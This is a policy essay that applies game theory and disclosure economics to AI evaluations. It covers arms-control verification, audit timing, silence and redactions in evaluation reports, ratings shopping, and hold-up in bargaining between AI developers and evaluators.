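Rival states have had to decide how much access to give inspectors for much longer than AI developers have. Arms races are expensive, so states should often prefer to agree on limits and inspect each other, yet they rarely do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse because the inspections that would prove their compliance would also show an enemy where to attack. The usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever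 they liked.

In their model, one state can arm in secret, and the other can respond by attacking or by arming too. Let τ be the probability that the second state detects secret arming in a given period. An agreement then has to meet two conditions:

- τ must be high enough that secret arming does not pay. The minimum is higher if the state can arm quickly or would gain a lot from it.
- τ must be low enough that the inspecting state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what its inspectors have learned. The maximum is lower if inspections give away a lot of militarily useful information.

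An agreement is possible only if the minimum access needed to deter cheating does not exceed the maximum access the inspected state will accept. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, both states would always prefer some agreement to an arms race, however tempting it was to cheat.

The historical cases fit this fairly well. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections and Britain resisted them for fear of exposing its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which each side could count by spying. Vaynman adds in a later book that political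 upheaval can make agreement easier. When the future is uncertain, states that had relied on informal understandings sign lightly monitored agreements as a hedge, and states that had expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

An inspection reveals more when other secrets are kept near the thing being checked. Verifying a ban on producing nuclear material requires visits to a few large plants, while verifying a ban on turning that material into weapons could require visits to many military bases, which hold unrelated secrets. A developer could limit what an evaluation reveals by storing incident logs separately from its training methods, so that an evaluator could read the logs without learning how to build the model.

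The conflict is probably milder for firms than for states. An evaluator does not plan to attack the owner, and a court can enforce a non-disclosure agreement between them. The main danger is that the evaluator leaks information to the owner's rivals, perhaps unintentionally, because people who work with several developers pick up know-how they can't easily forget.

### What technology can settle

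The parties would have less to argue about if the evaluator could learn only the answer to its question. Engineers have proposed several ways to get closer to this.

A *secure enclave* is a sealed part of a computer chip that runs programs without letting even the machine's operator read them. The owner loads the model, the evaluator loads the tests, and only the scores come out. Bucknall and colleagues describe an early trial that kept the weights secret but still revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. The trial could only run standard benchmarks, a serious limitation because an evaluator who finds something strange usually wants to change the test and look again. Using an enclave also doesn't ensure that the owner loaded the right model, and tools like this need to become more efficient before they can handle the largest models reliably.

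A *cryptographic commitment* addresses that last problem. Before the test, the owner publishes a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights. Any change to the weights would change the fingerprint, so the evaluator can later check that the released model is the one it tested. A *zero-knowledge proof* can also show that a result came from that model without revealing the model. But the proposals that Bucknall and colleagues review let the owner see the entire audit, so they protect only the owner. Bucknall and colleagues know of no work on proving that a developer isn't recording an evaluator's queries. A fingerprint of the weights also doesn't cover the instructions, filters and tools around a model, which can change its behavior just as much.

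The simplest remedy is to have a third party run the test. It sees both the model and the questions, and tells each side only what that side is entitled to know. This needs no new technology, but the model's owner has to give up some control, and both sides have to trust the third party with their secrets.

### Checking only when the news is bad

Because access is costly and risky, the parties might agree to use the deepest kind only when something looks wrong. A well-known argument for this comes from the economics of lending. Townsend, in *Optimal contracts and competitive markets with costly state verification* (1979), considered a lender who can learn how a project went only by paying for an audit. Gale and Hellwig developed the argument further in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts* (1985).

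Suppose a lender puts 44 into a project that will earn 20, 60 or 100 with equal probability. Only the borrower sees the earnings, and a check costs the lender 6. The lender needs to get back 44 on average after paying for checks. We can work out the best contract in three steps:

1. All reports that the lender does not check must lead to the same payment. Otherwise, the borrower would always choose the unchecked report with the lowest payment.
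2. A report that the lender does check cannot lead to a higher payment than this fixed amount, because the borrower would then give an unchecked report instead.
3. The lender therefore checks only when the borrower pays less than the fixed amount. To make this rare, the fixed amount should be as low as possible, and the lender can afford to lower it if it takes everything whenever it does check.

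The result is an ordinary loan. The borrower pays 59 or defaults, and if it defaults the lender checks and takes everything. The lender receives 59 in two cases out of three and 20 − 6 = 14 in the third, which averages 44. The borrower keeps 14 on average.

If the contract instead gives the lender 80% of the earnings, the lender receives 16, 48 or 80 when the borrower earns 20, 60 or 100. The lender has to check reports of both 20 and 60, because a borrower that earned 100 would otherwise claim to have earned less. On average, checks cost 4 instead of 2, and the borrower keeps only 12.

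This result assumes that both sides are risk neutral (they care only about average payoffs) and that the lender either always or never checks a given report. Townsend showed that checking at random can do better. The result also generally fails if there are several lenders or the borrower runs several risky projects at once.

In the loan, the lender can believe a borrower that claims to have earned 60 without checking, because the borrower must then pay 59. An owner, however, gives up nothing by claiming that its system is sound. In the worked example, the owner gains 2 from a clean result and loses 6 from a published flaw. If the evaluator checked only the owners that admitted to a flaw, no owner would admit to one, and the evaluator would never check anybody.

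Access "for cause" therefore needs a trigger that the owner doesn't control, such as an accident at a customer's site, a complaint from an employee or a strange result from the public version. Alternatively, the agreement could discourage false favorable reports, for instance by requiring the owner to pay heavy damages for them.

The lending argument applies almost directly in one situation, where the agreement obliges an owner to hand over a fixed list of documents but excuses it from handing over any that contain trade secrets. Claiming a trade secret resembles defaulting on a loan, because it releases the owner from a standard duty. The parties could then check only these claims, for example by letting a third party read each document that the owner withholds.

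### Why the evaluator might not check

The loan contract works only if the lender can commit to checks that it won't want to make. Only borrowers that really earned 20 default, so the lender already knows what a check would find and would rather take the 20 and save the 6 that a check costs. But if borrowers expect the lender to skip the check, one that earned 60 will also claim to have earned 20 and keep the other 40.

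The same thing happens between owners and evaluators. Suppose an owner decides whether to conceal a problem and an evaluator decides whether to check, each without seeing the other's choice. As in the worked example, a check costs 1 and finding a problem is worth 10. The owner gains 3 by concealing the problem if the evaluator doesn't check, and loses 9 if the evaluator does. Each cell gives the owner's payoff, then the evaluator's.

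| | Evaluator checks | Evaluator does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Owner conceals | −9, 9 | 3, 0 |
| Owner is open | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Neither side can settle on one choice. If the evaluator always checked, no owner would conceal anything, and the evaluator would stop checking. Owners would then start concealing again. The only stable outcome is one in which both sides are unpredictable:

- If the evaluator checks with probability *q*, an owner that conceals expects 3(1 − *q*) − 9*q* = 3 − 12*q*. This is zero when *q* is 1/4.
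- If a share *x* of owners conceal, a check is worth 10*x* − 1 to the evaluator. This is zero when *x* is 1/10.

The evaluator checks a quarter of owners, and a tenth of owners conceal something. Out of 1,000 owners, the evaluator checks 250, catching 25 of the 100 who conceal something and missing the other 75. The 25 discoveries are worth 250, which is what the checks cost.

Heavier penalties do not reduce concealment here. If an owner lost 21 instead of 9 when caught, the evaluator would need to check only an eighth of owners, but a tenth of owners would still conceal, because the share who conceal depends only on the evaluator's costs and gains. Lowering the cost of a check to 0.5 would reduce that share to a twentieth.

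If the evaluator can make a binding promise to check 26% of owners, an owner that conceals expects 3 − 12 × 0.26 = −0.12, so no owner conceals. The evaluator spends 260 on checks and finds nothing. If a discovery is worth 10 because it prevents 10 worth of harm, the 75 missed cases in the earlier outcome did 750 worth of harm, on top of the 250 spent on checks. The promise therefore reduces the total of harm and spending from 1,000 to 260.

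The promise to check is hard to keep once it has led all owners to be open. Every check then costs 1 and finds nothing, so the evaluator is tempted to skip it. The contract could remove the temptation by fixing the number of checks, having the owner pay for them in advance and letting a third party draw the dates. An evaluator that expects to deal with the same owners again also has a reputation to protect.

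The depth of access also matters. If a check finds only half of what owners conceal, the evaluator has to check more than half of the owners to deter concealment. If it finds only a quarter, checking every owner is barely enough, and below that no number of checks will deter them. Parties can therefore negotiate hard over the number of visits and still fail to deter concealment if the evaluator sees too little on each visit.

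The lack of a binding promise to audit can also change what the parties agree to do. Khalil's *Auditing without Commitment* (1997) studies a buyer who hires a supplier that alone knows its costs. If the buyer can commit to audits, the best contract requires a high-cost supplier to produce less than the efficient amount. If the buyer cannot commit, some suppliers cheat, the buyer audits at random, and the best contract requires a high-cost supplier to produce more than the efficient amount. The contract then has to give the buyer a reason to audit as well as give the supplier a reason to be honest.

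### What to announce and what to keep secret

An evaluator can announce some parts of its plan and keep others secret, and it should treat each part differently. For example, it can promise to check 26% of owners without saying which ones.

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models an auditor who tests whether a company has removed people's data from a trained AI model after those people requested it. Removal makes the model worse, so the company wants to remove as little as possible. If the auditor chooses the number of tests in secret, the choice cannot influence the company, so the auditor picks the number that brings in the most fines net of costs. If the auditor announces the number beforehand, it can take the company's response into account.

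Announcing the amount of testing in advance always leaves the auditor better off by its own standards, but it doesn't always help the people whose data is at stake. An auditor that cares mostly about fines and costs announces fewer tests than it would have run in secret, and the company removes the data less thoroughly. The inspection game had a better result because its evaluator wanted to prevent harm. Whether an owner should know the amount of testing in advance therefore depends on the evaluator's goals, and an evaluator with a tight budget may use the announcement to test less.

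The timing of checks depends on what they are for. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm whose quality depends on its effort over time and whose reputation depends on what inspections find. If the inspector mainly wants to give the firm a reason to work hard, it should inspect at random, with the same chance of a visit at every moment, because a firm that knows the date of the next review can relax after the last one. If the inspector mainly wants up-to-date information, it should inspect at regular intervals, because random visits sometimes come too soon to learn anything new or too late. An agreement can include both, such as a fixed quarterly report for the public and surprise checks on whether the owner follows its own rules.

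Owners also respond to where an evaluator looks. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an auditor with limited capacity to follow up on different kinds of harm, and a developer that sees the auditor's plan and wants to avoid exposure at the lowest cost. In one example, three harms are equally large, but society cares three times as much about the first. If the auditor divides its attention evenly, the developer reduces each harm by about 16%. If the auditor concentrates on the first, the developer reduces that one by 31% and the other two by 5%.

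The second plan is better in this example because the neglected harms matter less. Otherwise, a developer can learn from an announced plan which problems it can safely ignore. This result is theoretical, uses made-up numbers, and assumes the auditor knows all the harms in advance. A real evaluator often doesn't, which is a good reason to keep some capacity for things outside the plan.

The content of the tests is the most important thing to keep secret. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) compares a published list of tasks with a single task that the evaluator draws at random from a list the developer can't see. If the list is published, the developer trains its model for those tasks, but if it is hidden, the developer does best by training for everything that might come up. This can include problems the evaluator doesn't know about, as long as the developer thinks the evaluator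 might know about them.

Evaluators prefer to use many tasks because a single one gives a noisy score, but with each task the developer learns more about what they tend to ask, so the secret is gradually lost. Truong and colleagues calculate an upper limit on how far the developer can drift from what society wants. As a share of its maximum, this limit is *kt*/(*kt* + *N*), where *k* is the number of tasks in each round, *t* the number of rounds and *N* the number of possible tasks. With 10 tasks a round out of 1,000 possible, the limit is 9% of its maximum after 10 rounds and 50% after 100. The evaluator can slow this rise by using fewer tasks in each round, or counter it by continually adding new kinds of tasks.

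An evaluator can keep its tests secret and still follow the advice of Kalkar and colleagues to record its plan before starting. It can publish a fingerprint of the test plan before testing begins, just as an owner can publish a fingerprint of its model, and reveal the plan afterwards. The owner can then check that the evaluator did not change the standard after seeing the results.

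## Who controls the findings, and what silence reveals

When the tests end, the owner and evaluator know the results and the audience does not. If the tests found a flaw, the owner in the worked example loses 6 by publishing it and would rather say nothing. Whether silence helps depends on what the audience infers from it. In the early 1980s two economists showed that, under certain conditions, the right to hide bad news has no value if the audience is skeptical.

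### Why hiding a result can fail

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the exact number. She cannot lie, but she can be vague. If she says nothing, buyers can infer that the box is empty, because if it held any apples she would have said so and got a better price. If she says "at least six", they can infer that it holds exactly six, because with seven she would have said seven. Buyers therefore pay the lowest price consistent with what she says, and she does best by giving the exact number. Economists call this *unraveling*.

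The argument works only if the seller can state the number and prove it at almost no cost. This is possible for a count of oranges or the weight of a diamond, but not for a promise that the product will make the buyer happy, because no third party can check it. When the condition holds, a law against lying is enough to bring out the truth, and a law requiring disclosure adds nothing. Grossman also assumes that the seller and buyer never deal with each other again, so the seller ends up telling the truth despite having reason to mislead and no reputation to protect.

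Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can report or conceal each one. The proof is short:

1. The salesman can always report everything. He will report less only if that leaves the buyer's estimate of the product at least as high as the full truth would.
2. A buyer who understands the salesman's motives is right on average, so the buyer's estimates, averaged over all the cases that could arise, equal the average truth.
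3. Estimates that are never below the truth, and equal to it on average, must equal it every time.

The worked example has only two possible results, so unraveling takes a single step. If everyone knows that the evaluation took place, a sound owner publishes because a clean result is worth 2 to it. The audience therefore knows that only flawed owners stay silent, and a flawed owner loses 6 whether it publishes or not.

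Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports his most favorable results, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. Someone who reads five results that the owner chose from forty should likewise assume that the other 35 are no better than the worst of the five.

When quality is too hard to verify, Grossman suggests that a seller can offer a warranty instead. A car buyer cannot easily check how well the manufacturer built the car, but anyone can see whether it breaks down. A good manufacturer can therefore offer a full warranty, and buyers suspect manufacturers that offer less. An owner that cannot give anyone access to its system could similarly accept liability for harm the system causes. This works only if people can trace the harm to the system, which is harder with a biased lending model than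 with a car that breaks down.

### What silence means when nobody knows about the test

Milgrom noted a weak spot in his own model, which assumes the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested, but did not work out, a version in which the amount of data the salesman holds varies and the buyer cannot see it. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. He answered that investors cannot be sure the manager has any such information, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

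Let *k* be the probability that an evaluation took place, and suppose that owners publish clean results and withhold flaws. Take 1,000 owners and set *k* at 0.5. Of the 500 that had an evaluation, 400 publish a clean result and 100 hide a flaw. The other 500 have nothing to publish, and 100 of those have a flaw that nobody has found. That leaves 600 silent owners, 200 of them flawed, so silence raises the audience's belief in a flaw from one fifth to one third. In general:

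- Probability of silence: (1 − *k*) + 0.2*k* = 1 − 0.8*k*
- Probability of silence and a flaw: 0.2, since a flawed owner is silent either way
- Probability of a flaw, given silence: 0.2/(1 − 0.8*k*)

| Probability that an evaluation took place | Probability of a flaw, given silence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.75 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 71% |
| 1 | 100% |

Silence hides a flaw well unless the audience is nearly certain that an evaluation took place. If the audience puts the probability of an evaluation at 0.9, a silent owner still gets some benefit of the doubt, which disappears completely only when the probability reaches 1.

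Suspicion of silence also harms owners that have hidden nothing. Suppose an owner's loss grows in proportion to the audience's suspicion, from 0 when the audience puts the chance of a flaw at 20% to 6 when it is certain. At *k* = 0.5, each silent owner then loses 1. An owner that hides a flaw loses 1 instead of 6, but the 500 owners that never had an evaluation also lose 1 each.

With more than two possible results, the middling ones stay hidden as well. In the apple example, suppose every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely and there is a one in four chance that the seller never counted. A seller who has counted announces any number above 33 and otherwise stays silent, and buyers pay for 33 apples when she is silent. Half the silent boxes are uncounted and hold 50 apples on average, and the other half are counted and hold about 17, so the overall average is 33. A seller who counted 30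 apples therefore does better by saying nothing.

Her choice can change if buyers learn something from another source. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) shows that when investors independently learn bad news, they can sometimes catch a manager who has been withholding information. If buyers discover that the box holds at most 50 apples, the price of a silent box falls from 33 to about 17. A seller with 25 apples now discloses her count to show that the box is better than buyers feared, which reveals that she knew the count all along. Similarly, if an owner releases a fairly reassuring evaluation just after an accident, and it is dated well before the accident, people may conclude that the owner had been withholding it.

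#### Other innocent reasons for silence

In the formula, *k* is the probability that a sound owner would have had a clean result and published it. A lower *k* makes a flawed owner's silence weaker evidence of a flaw, whatever the reason a sound owner might be silent.

In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's tests are occasionally inconclusive. A seller who learns that the product is good says so, but one who learns that it is bad stays silent and looks the same to buyers as one whose tests were inconclusive. Announcing that an evaluation took place therefore does not fully solve the problem. If one evaluation in four is inconclusive and the owner need not say so, the chance of a flaw is 50% when the owner stays silent after a publicly known evaluation. An agreement that requires the evaluator to publish inconclusive results prevents owners from hiding bad results this way.

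Publication may also be costly. Verrecchia (1983), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, studied managers who are known to be informed but bear a cost when they disclose, such as giving useful information to competitors. Suppose it costs the apple seller 10 to announce her count. Silent boxes then sell for 10, the average of the counts from 0 to 20. She announces only if her count exceeds 20, because with exactly 20 she gets 10 whether or not she announces.

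A narrow redaction right can therefore work against an owner that wants to hide a flaw, because publishing costs the owner less when it can remove its trade secrets from the report. If publishing cost the apple seller 2 instead of 10, the seller would hide only counts below 4. An owner that can redact its secrets and still refuses to publish anything can no longer offer its best excuse, that the report would reveal them.

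Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, compare the two explanations for silence in a stock market where some investors have their own information. In both cases, managers disclose only news that is good enough. When managers are known to be informed but disclosure is costly, the shares trade below the cash flows investors can expect. When investors doubt that the manager knows anything, the shares can trade above them. In the model, public information from other sources can lead managers to disclose more, contrary to the common intuition that it makes disclosure unnecessary. An evaluator that cannot publish its own findings might still get some of them disclosed by publishing what it can learn from outside.

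### Silent exits and missing passages

The same arithmetic shows how much a silent exit hides. Suppose an AI developer is missing from METR's spring 2026 report, and that companies withdrew when METR found a flaw and not otherwise. If readers initially saw a 10% chance that this developer had taken part and a 20% chance that it had a flaw, its absence should raise their belief in a flaw to just under 22%, a change almost nobody would notice.

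Naming a company that withdrew would change this. Companies also leave for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of staff to answer questions. If one in ten sound companies would leave for such reasons, and every flawed one would leave too, a company named as having withdrawn would have a 71% chance of having a flaw. Publishing the number of withdrawals without the names would be a compromise, but it could cast unfair suspicion on companies that never withdrew. Suppose one company withdrew because of a flaw, and readers can think of four that it might have been. They would then raise their estimate of the chance of a flaw to 40% for each of the four, including the three that did not withdraw.

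For redactions, it matters most whether the evaluator may mention them. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 evaluation reports contain a damaging passage, which the owner has cut on the pretext of confidentiality. In another 100 reports the owner cuts a harmless passage that really does contain a trade secret. What readers should conclude depends on the rule:

| Rule | What readers see | Chance of a damaging passage |
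|---|---|---|
| The evaluator may not mention cuts | 1,000 reports that all look complete | 20% |
| The evaluator may mention that it cut something | 700 complete reports | 0% |
| | 300 reports with a cut | 67% |
| The evaluator may also say whether the cut matters to its conclusions | 800 reports with no cut that matters | 0% |
| | 200 reports with a cut that matters | 100% |

A ban on mentioning redactions does the most harm to owners whose systems are sound. Readers can't tell their complete reports from ones with bad findings removed, so publishing a report reassures nobody. If evaluators can mention redactions but not explain them, owners who redact for legitimate reasons still come under suspicion. If evaluators can also say which redactions matter, owners gain nothing by removing bad findings.

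The evaluators inside OpenAI in the summer of 2026 worked under the first of these rules. Charnock and colleagues recommend the last, and METR came close to it in the spring. METR stated at the top of its report that, except where the text noted otherwise, no company had removed anything important to METR's conclusions. If METR had thought a removal important, it would have had to qualify that statement, and readers would have seen the qualification. Readers still depend on METR's judgment, which METR describes as subjective.

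Even a complete list of the companies' redactions would leave out what the evaluator chose not to write. METR acknowledges that it sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the core assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Some of this is ordinary editing, since a report should not contain weak claims, but METR also says that its need for good relationships with the companies affected such decisions.

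Charnock and colleagues set out four levels of public disclosure, which are nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary and a detailed report. The step from nothing to a bare statement may matter more than either of the others. Once the public knows that a review took place, it can ask for the result, and an owner with a clean result has good reason to provide it. This works only if the contract lets the owner publish. If every result must stay secret, the public can infer nothing from an owner's silence, and owners with clean results again lose the most.

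### Whether people draw the conclusion

The argument so far assumes a perfectly rational audience. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this assumption with a laboratory game. One player, the sender, saw a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and chose whether to show it to another player, the receiver. Senders could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more for higher ones. If both reason as Grossman's buyers and seller do, every sender with a 2 or higher shows it, and a receiver who sees nothing guesses 1.

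Senders showed high numbers but hid low ones. How much they hid depended strongly on what they believed receivers would do, and those beliefs were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, receivers were not skeptical enough about hidden numbers, judging by both their guesses and their reported beliefs. Suppose senders hide every 1 and 2 and show the rest. The hidden numbers then average 1.5, but if a receiver who is shown nothing guesses 2.5, a sender with a 2 gains by hiding it. Hiding low numbers was therefore a sensible response to overly trusting receivers.

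In the worked example, if half the audience reads nothing into silence and the other half is certain it means a flaw, an owner that hides a flaw loses 3 instead of 6. An owner that can withhold its result then expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.0 instead of 0.4, even though everybody knows that the evaluation took place. Hiding a flaw is better for the owner than disclosing it whenever anyone in the audience reads nothing into silence.

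Results from a game with a number between 1 and 5 may apply poorly to investors or regulators, who have experience, advisers and more at stake. But receivers in the game were too trusting when they lacked repeated feedback, and the audience for evaluations gets very little feedback. Someone who relied on an owner whose report was never published may never learn what was in it.

Published reports also contain gaps that readers easily miss. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, published from 2023 to 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. They gave each topic 0 if the report omitted it, 1 for minimal coverage and 2 for full coverage. The average score was 1.25 for what the evaluation covered, 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. The scores measure how much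 the reports explain, so a report that said it had no independent review and explained why could get full marks for that topic.

When nearly all reports leave out what access the evaluator had, a reader cannot infer from the omission that a particular evaluator had very little. A standard list of topics would help, because a blank next to "access" is much easier to notice than a missing paragraph. Staufer and colleagues propose a fixed template of this kind, the audit card, and suggest redacting confidential entries.

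### Who owns the result

Apart from redactions, an agreement has to settle who decides whether the result is published at all. Economists who study ratings and certificates consider a rating to be the client's property if the client can suppress it. Under OpenAI's 2025 contract terms, testers needed written approval to publish, so OpenAI effectively owned their results. In METR's spring report, ownership was divided because each company controlled its own non-public facts and METR controlled the conclusions.

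An evaluator that owns the result may publish little of it. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a certifier that can see a product's quality perfectly and commits in advance to a fee and to what it will reveal. Suppose the apple seller cannot prove her count, but one certifier can look inside the box. Buyers assume that a box without a certificate is empty. The certifier can then charge just under 50 and reveal only that the seller paid for an examination. Every seller pays, because an uncertified box sells for nothing. Certified boxes sell for the average, 50, almost all of which goes to the certifier, and buyers learn nothing new.

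Lizzeri's certifier reveals whether a product meets a minimum standard if some products are not worth selling. Competition can make certifiers reveal much more, because a seller with a high-quality product will go to a certifier that publishes the product's exact quality. The result assumes that the certifier cares only about fees, so it fits a commercial rating firm better than a public institute. It is still a good reason to ask what a seal of approval rules out, since an owner may be paying mainly to avoid being taken for one without a seal.

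Faure-Grimaud, Peyrache and Quesada (2009) found in *The Ownership of Ratings* that a certifier lets its clients hide their ratings only if the clients are sufficiently unsure of their own quality. The worked example shows why. An owner that knows its system is sound would pay nothing for the right to hide a flaw. If the audience draws no conclusion from silence, an owner that is 80% sure expects 1.6 with the right and 0.4 without it, so it would pay up to 1.2 more for an evaluation that it can hide. A certifier that depends on fees therefore has a good reason to sell this right. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues also found that competition among certifiers can reduce the information that reaches the market, whereas in Lizzeri's model it can increase it. Competing certifiers reveal more to attract confident clients, but they also attract less confident ones by letting them hide more.

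Clients also care whether anyone learns that they applied. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) models sellers who can apply to certifiers with different standards. A public rejection stigmatizes the product, so under some conditions sellers start with a demanding certifier that keeps rejections secret and, if rejected, try a more lenient one. Researchers do much the same when they submit a paper to the best journal first, because journals do not announce rejections. A buyer who sees a certificate from a lenient certifier should therefore wonder whether a stricter one rejected the product.

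### Shopping among evaluators

An owner that controls its results can also commission several evaluations and publish only the best. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) model this for credit ratings in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*. In their model, each rating agency gives an honest, unbiased estimate, but the issuer of a security sees several and discloses the most favorable. The published ratings are therefore too high on average, and investors who don't allow for the selection pay too much.

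Ratings are inflated more when the agencies disagree more. Shopping gains the issuer little on a simple security, because the agencies' estimates nearly coincide, but estimates for a complex security can differ widely, and the best of several may be far too generous. More agencies make the problem worse, because the issuer has more estimates to choose from.

Let the test in the worked example be less than perfect. It always passes a sound system, but it also passes a flawed one 20% of the time. If the owner commissions one evaluation and publishes a clean result, the chance of a flaw falls from 20% to about 5%:

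0.2 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 0.04/0.84 ≈ 0.048

If the owner commissions three evaluations that err independently, a flawed system gets at least one clean result with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. The chance that a system with a published clean result is flawed is then 0.0976/0.8976, or about 11%. A reader who thinks there was only one evaluation underestimates the risk by more than half. If the three evaluators use the same method and make the same mistakes, the chance stays at about 5%, because the owner has no differing results to choose from.

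Evaluations of advanced AI systems probably resemble ratings of complex securities. The tests are new, evaluators use different methods, and access varies between agreements, so honest evaluators can easily reach different conclusions about the same model. A developer that quotes one favorable evaluation at launch tells readers little about the model unless they know how many evaluations it commissioned. A contract clause that lets every evaluator announce that it has begun work would give readers that number without revealing any findings.

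### When a duty to publish discourages testing

A law could require owners to publish every result they have. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that this duty has a drawback when the seller also decides whether to test, because it gives a seller who has not tested a convincing excuse for silence.

An owner with no duty to publish findings can publish a clean result and hide a flaw. If it can also have the evaluation done privately and for free, testing seems to carry no risk, so every owner does it. The audience works this out and treats silence as proof of a flaw, so owners end up publishing every result. An owner that would have preferred not to know cannot opt out, because nobody would believe that it hadn't tested.

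If the law requires owners to publish test results, a law-abiding owner that says nothing must not have tested. The audience therefore has no reason to suspect it of hiding a bad result, and it loses nothing by staying silent. An owner that is 70% sure its system is sound expects a payoff of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 6 = −0.4 from testing and publishing, and zero from not testing, so it doesn't test and there are no results to publish. Without the duty to publish, the same owner would have tested, since it would have lost 6 by staying silent.

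The argument against a duty to disclose is weaker than it looks because it assumes a skeptical audience, which Jin and colleagues did not find. If people are trusting, owners without a duty can test privately and hide any flaws. An owner that is 80% sure of passing tests even under a duty, because its expected payoff from testing is 0.4, and the duty makes any flaws public. The duty therefore helps when owners are confident and audiences are trusting, but does harm when owners have doubts and audiences are wary. Testing also costs money, which reduces voluntary testing with or without a duty.

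The simplest way to avoid the trade-off is not to let the owner decide whether to test. Illinois requires a yearly outside audit of large AI developers, so they cannot use never having looked as an excuse. Where no law requires a test, a public record of who has commissioned an evaluation would partly have the same effect, because the audience would no longer have to guess whether a silent owner has something to publish.

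## Whether it helps to settle terms after the results are known

An owner and an evaluator who cannot agree on publication could run the test first and bargain over the findings afterwards. In the worked example the system is sound four times out of five, so a clause about flaws could take weeks to negotiate and would usually go unused. Waiting also lets the parties argue about one actual finding instead of everything a test might turn up. But by then at least one of them may have a reason not to cooperate. Whether waiting helps depends on what each side knows at each point, and on whether one side can pay the other once the result is in.

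### When both sides learn the result together

In the worked example, nobody knows beforehand whether the system is sound, and both sides see the result. Suppose they sign a contract only for access, and the owner keeps control of publication. The owner publishes a clean result and gains 2. Publishing a flaw costs the owner 6 and is worth 10 to the evaluator, so together they gain 4 by publishing it. The evaluator can buy the owner's consent for any price between 6 and 10. If they split the gain equally, the evaluator pays 8 and each side gains 2. They publish every flaw, just as they would if they had agreed at the start to publish everything.

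The evaluator can foresee this, however. It expects to find a flaw one time in five and to gain 2 when it does, so a test that costs 1 has an expected return of 0.2 × 2 − 1 = −0.6, and the evaluator never runs it. This is *hold-up*, in which one side extracts better terms because the other has already spent effort or money. By the time they bargain, the evaluator has spent its 1, and the owner has no reason to reimburse any of it. Tougher bargaining would not help, because even if the evaluator paid only 6 and kept the whole gain of 4, it would expect 0.2 × 4 − 1 = −0.2.

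The owner also loses, because it would have expected 2 from the test and now gets nothing. It can save the deal by paying the evaluator a flat fee between 0.6 and 2 before the test. The parties can therefore decide about publication later if they agree early on who pays for the work. They could also give the evaluator the right to publish from the start. The evaluator then does not need to buy consent, and the payoffs are 0.4 for the owner and 1 for the evaluator, as under the early agreement.

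Bargaining afterwards also weakens the owner's reasons to be careful. An owner that is paid 8 for publishing a flaw that costs it 6 nets 2, the same as it gains from a clean result, so raising the chance that the system is sound from 0.8 to 0.9 is worth nothing to it. Under early full publication, a clean result is worth 8 more to the owner than a flawed one, so the same improvement is worth 0.8.

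Payment draws out information, but the informed side can take most of the benefit. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, model an adviser who can charge a share of the other side's reward. If the share is small, the adviser reveals only enough to keep the other side listening. If it is large enough, the adviser reveals everything. In one example, a professor recommends students to a recruiter. A third of the students are strong, and the professor gains 1 whenever the recruiter hires any student. The recruiter gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 1 from hiring a weak one. The professor does best by recommending every strong student and half of the weak ones, which earns him 2/3 on average and the recruiter nothing. Recommending only the strong students would earn each of them 1/3, so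 the recruiter would have to hand over its entire gain for the professor to do as well by being honest.

#### Why money rarely changes hands

Independence rules usually forbid payments that depend on findings. American securities rules, for example, treat an auditor as no longer independent if it works for an audit client for a fee that depends on the result. People who use an evaluation have to trust that the evaluator has no stake in the result. If the owner pays the evaluator after a flaw turns up, the owner appears to be buying silence, and often that would be true.

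A payment from the evaluator to the owner also causes problems. An owner that could plant a harmless flaw would collect 8 for it. An evaluator that has to pay 8 for each flaw it publishes will prefer not to find flaws that are worth less than 8 to it. A public institute would also have to explain to taxpayers why it pays companies for evidence of their own failures.

Without payments, the owner refuses to publish a flaw. The evaluator expects to lose the whole cost of the test, so it won't run the test unless someone covers that cost, and even then the flaws it finds remain unpublished. The parties may still bargain over things other than money, such as softer wording or better access next time. These concessions are harder to detect than payments and may do more damage, because the evaluator weakens the report to get it published.

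#### Whose gains count in the bargain

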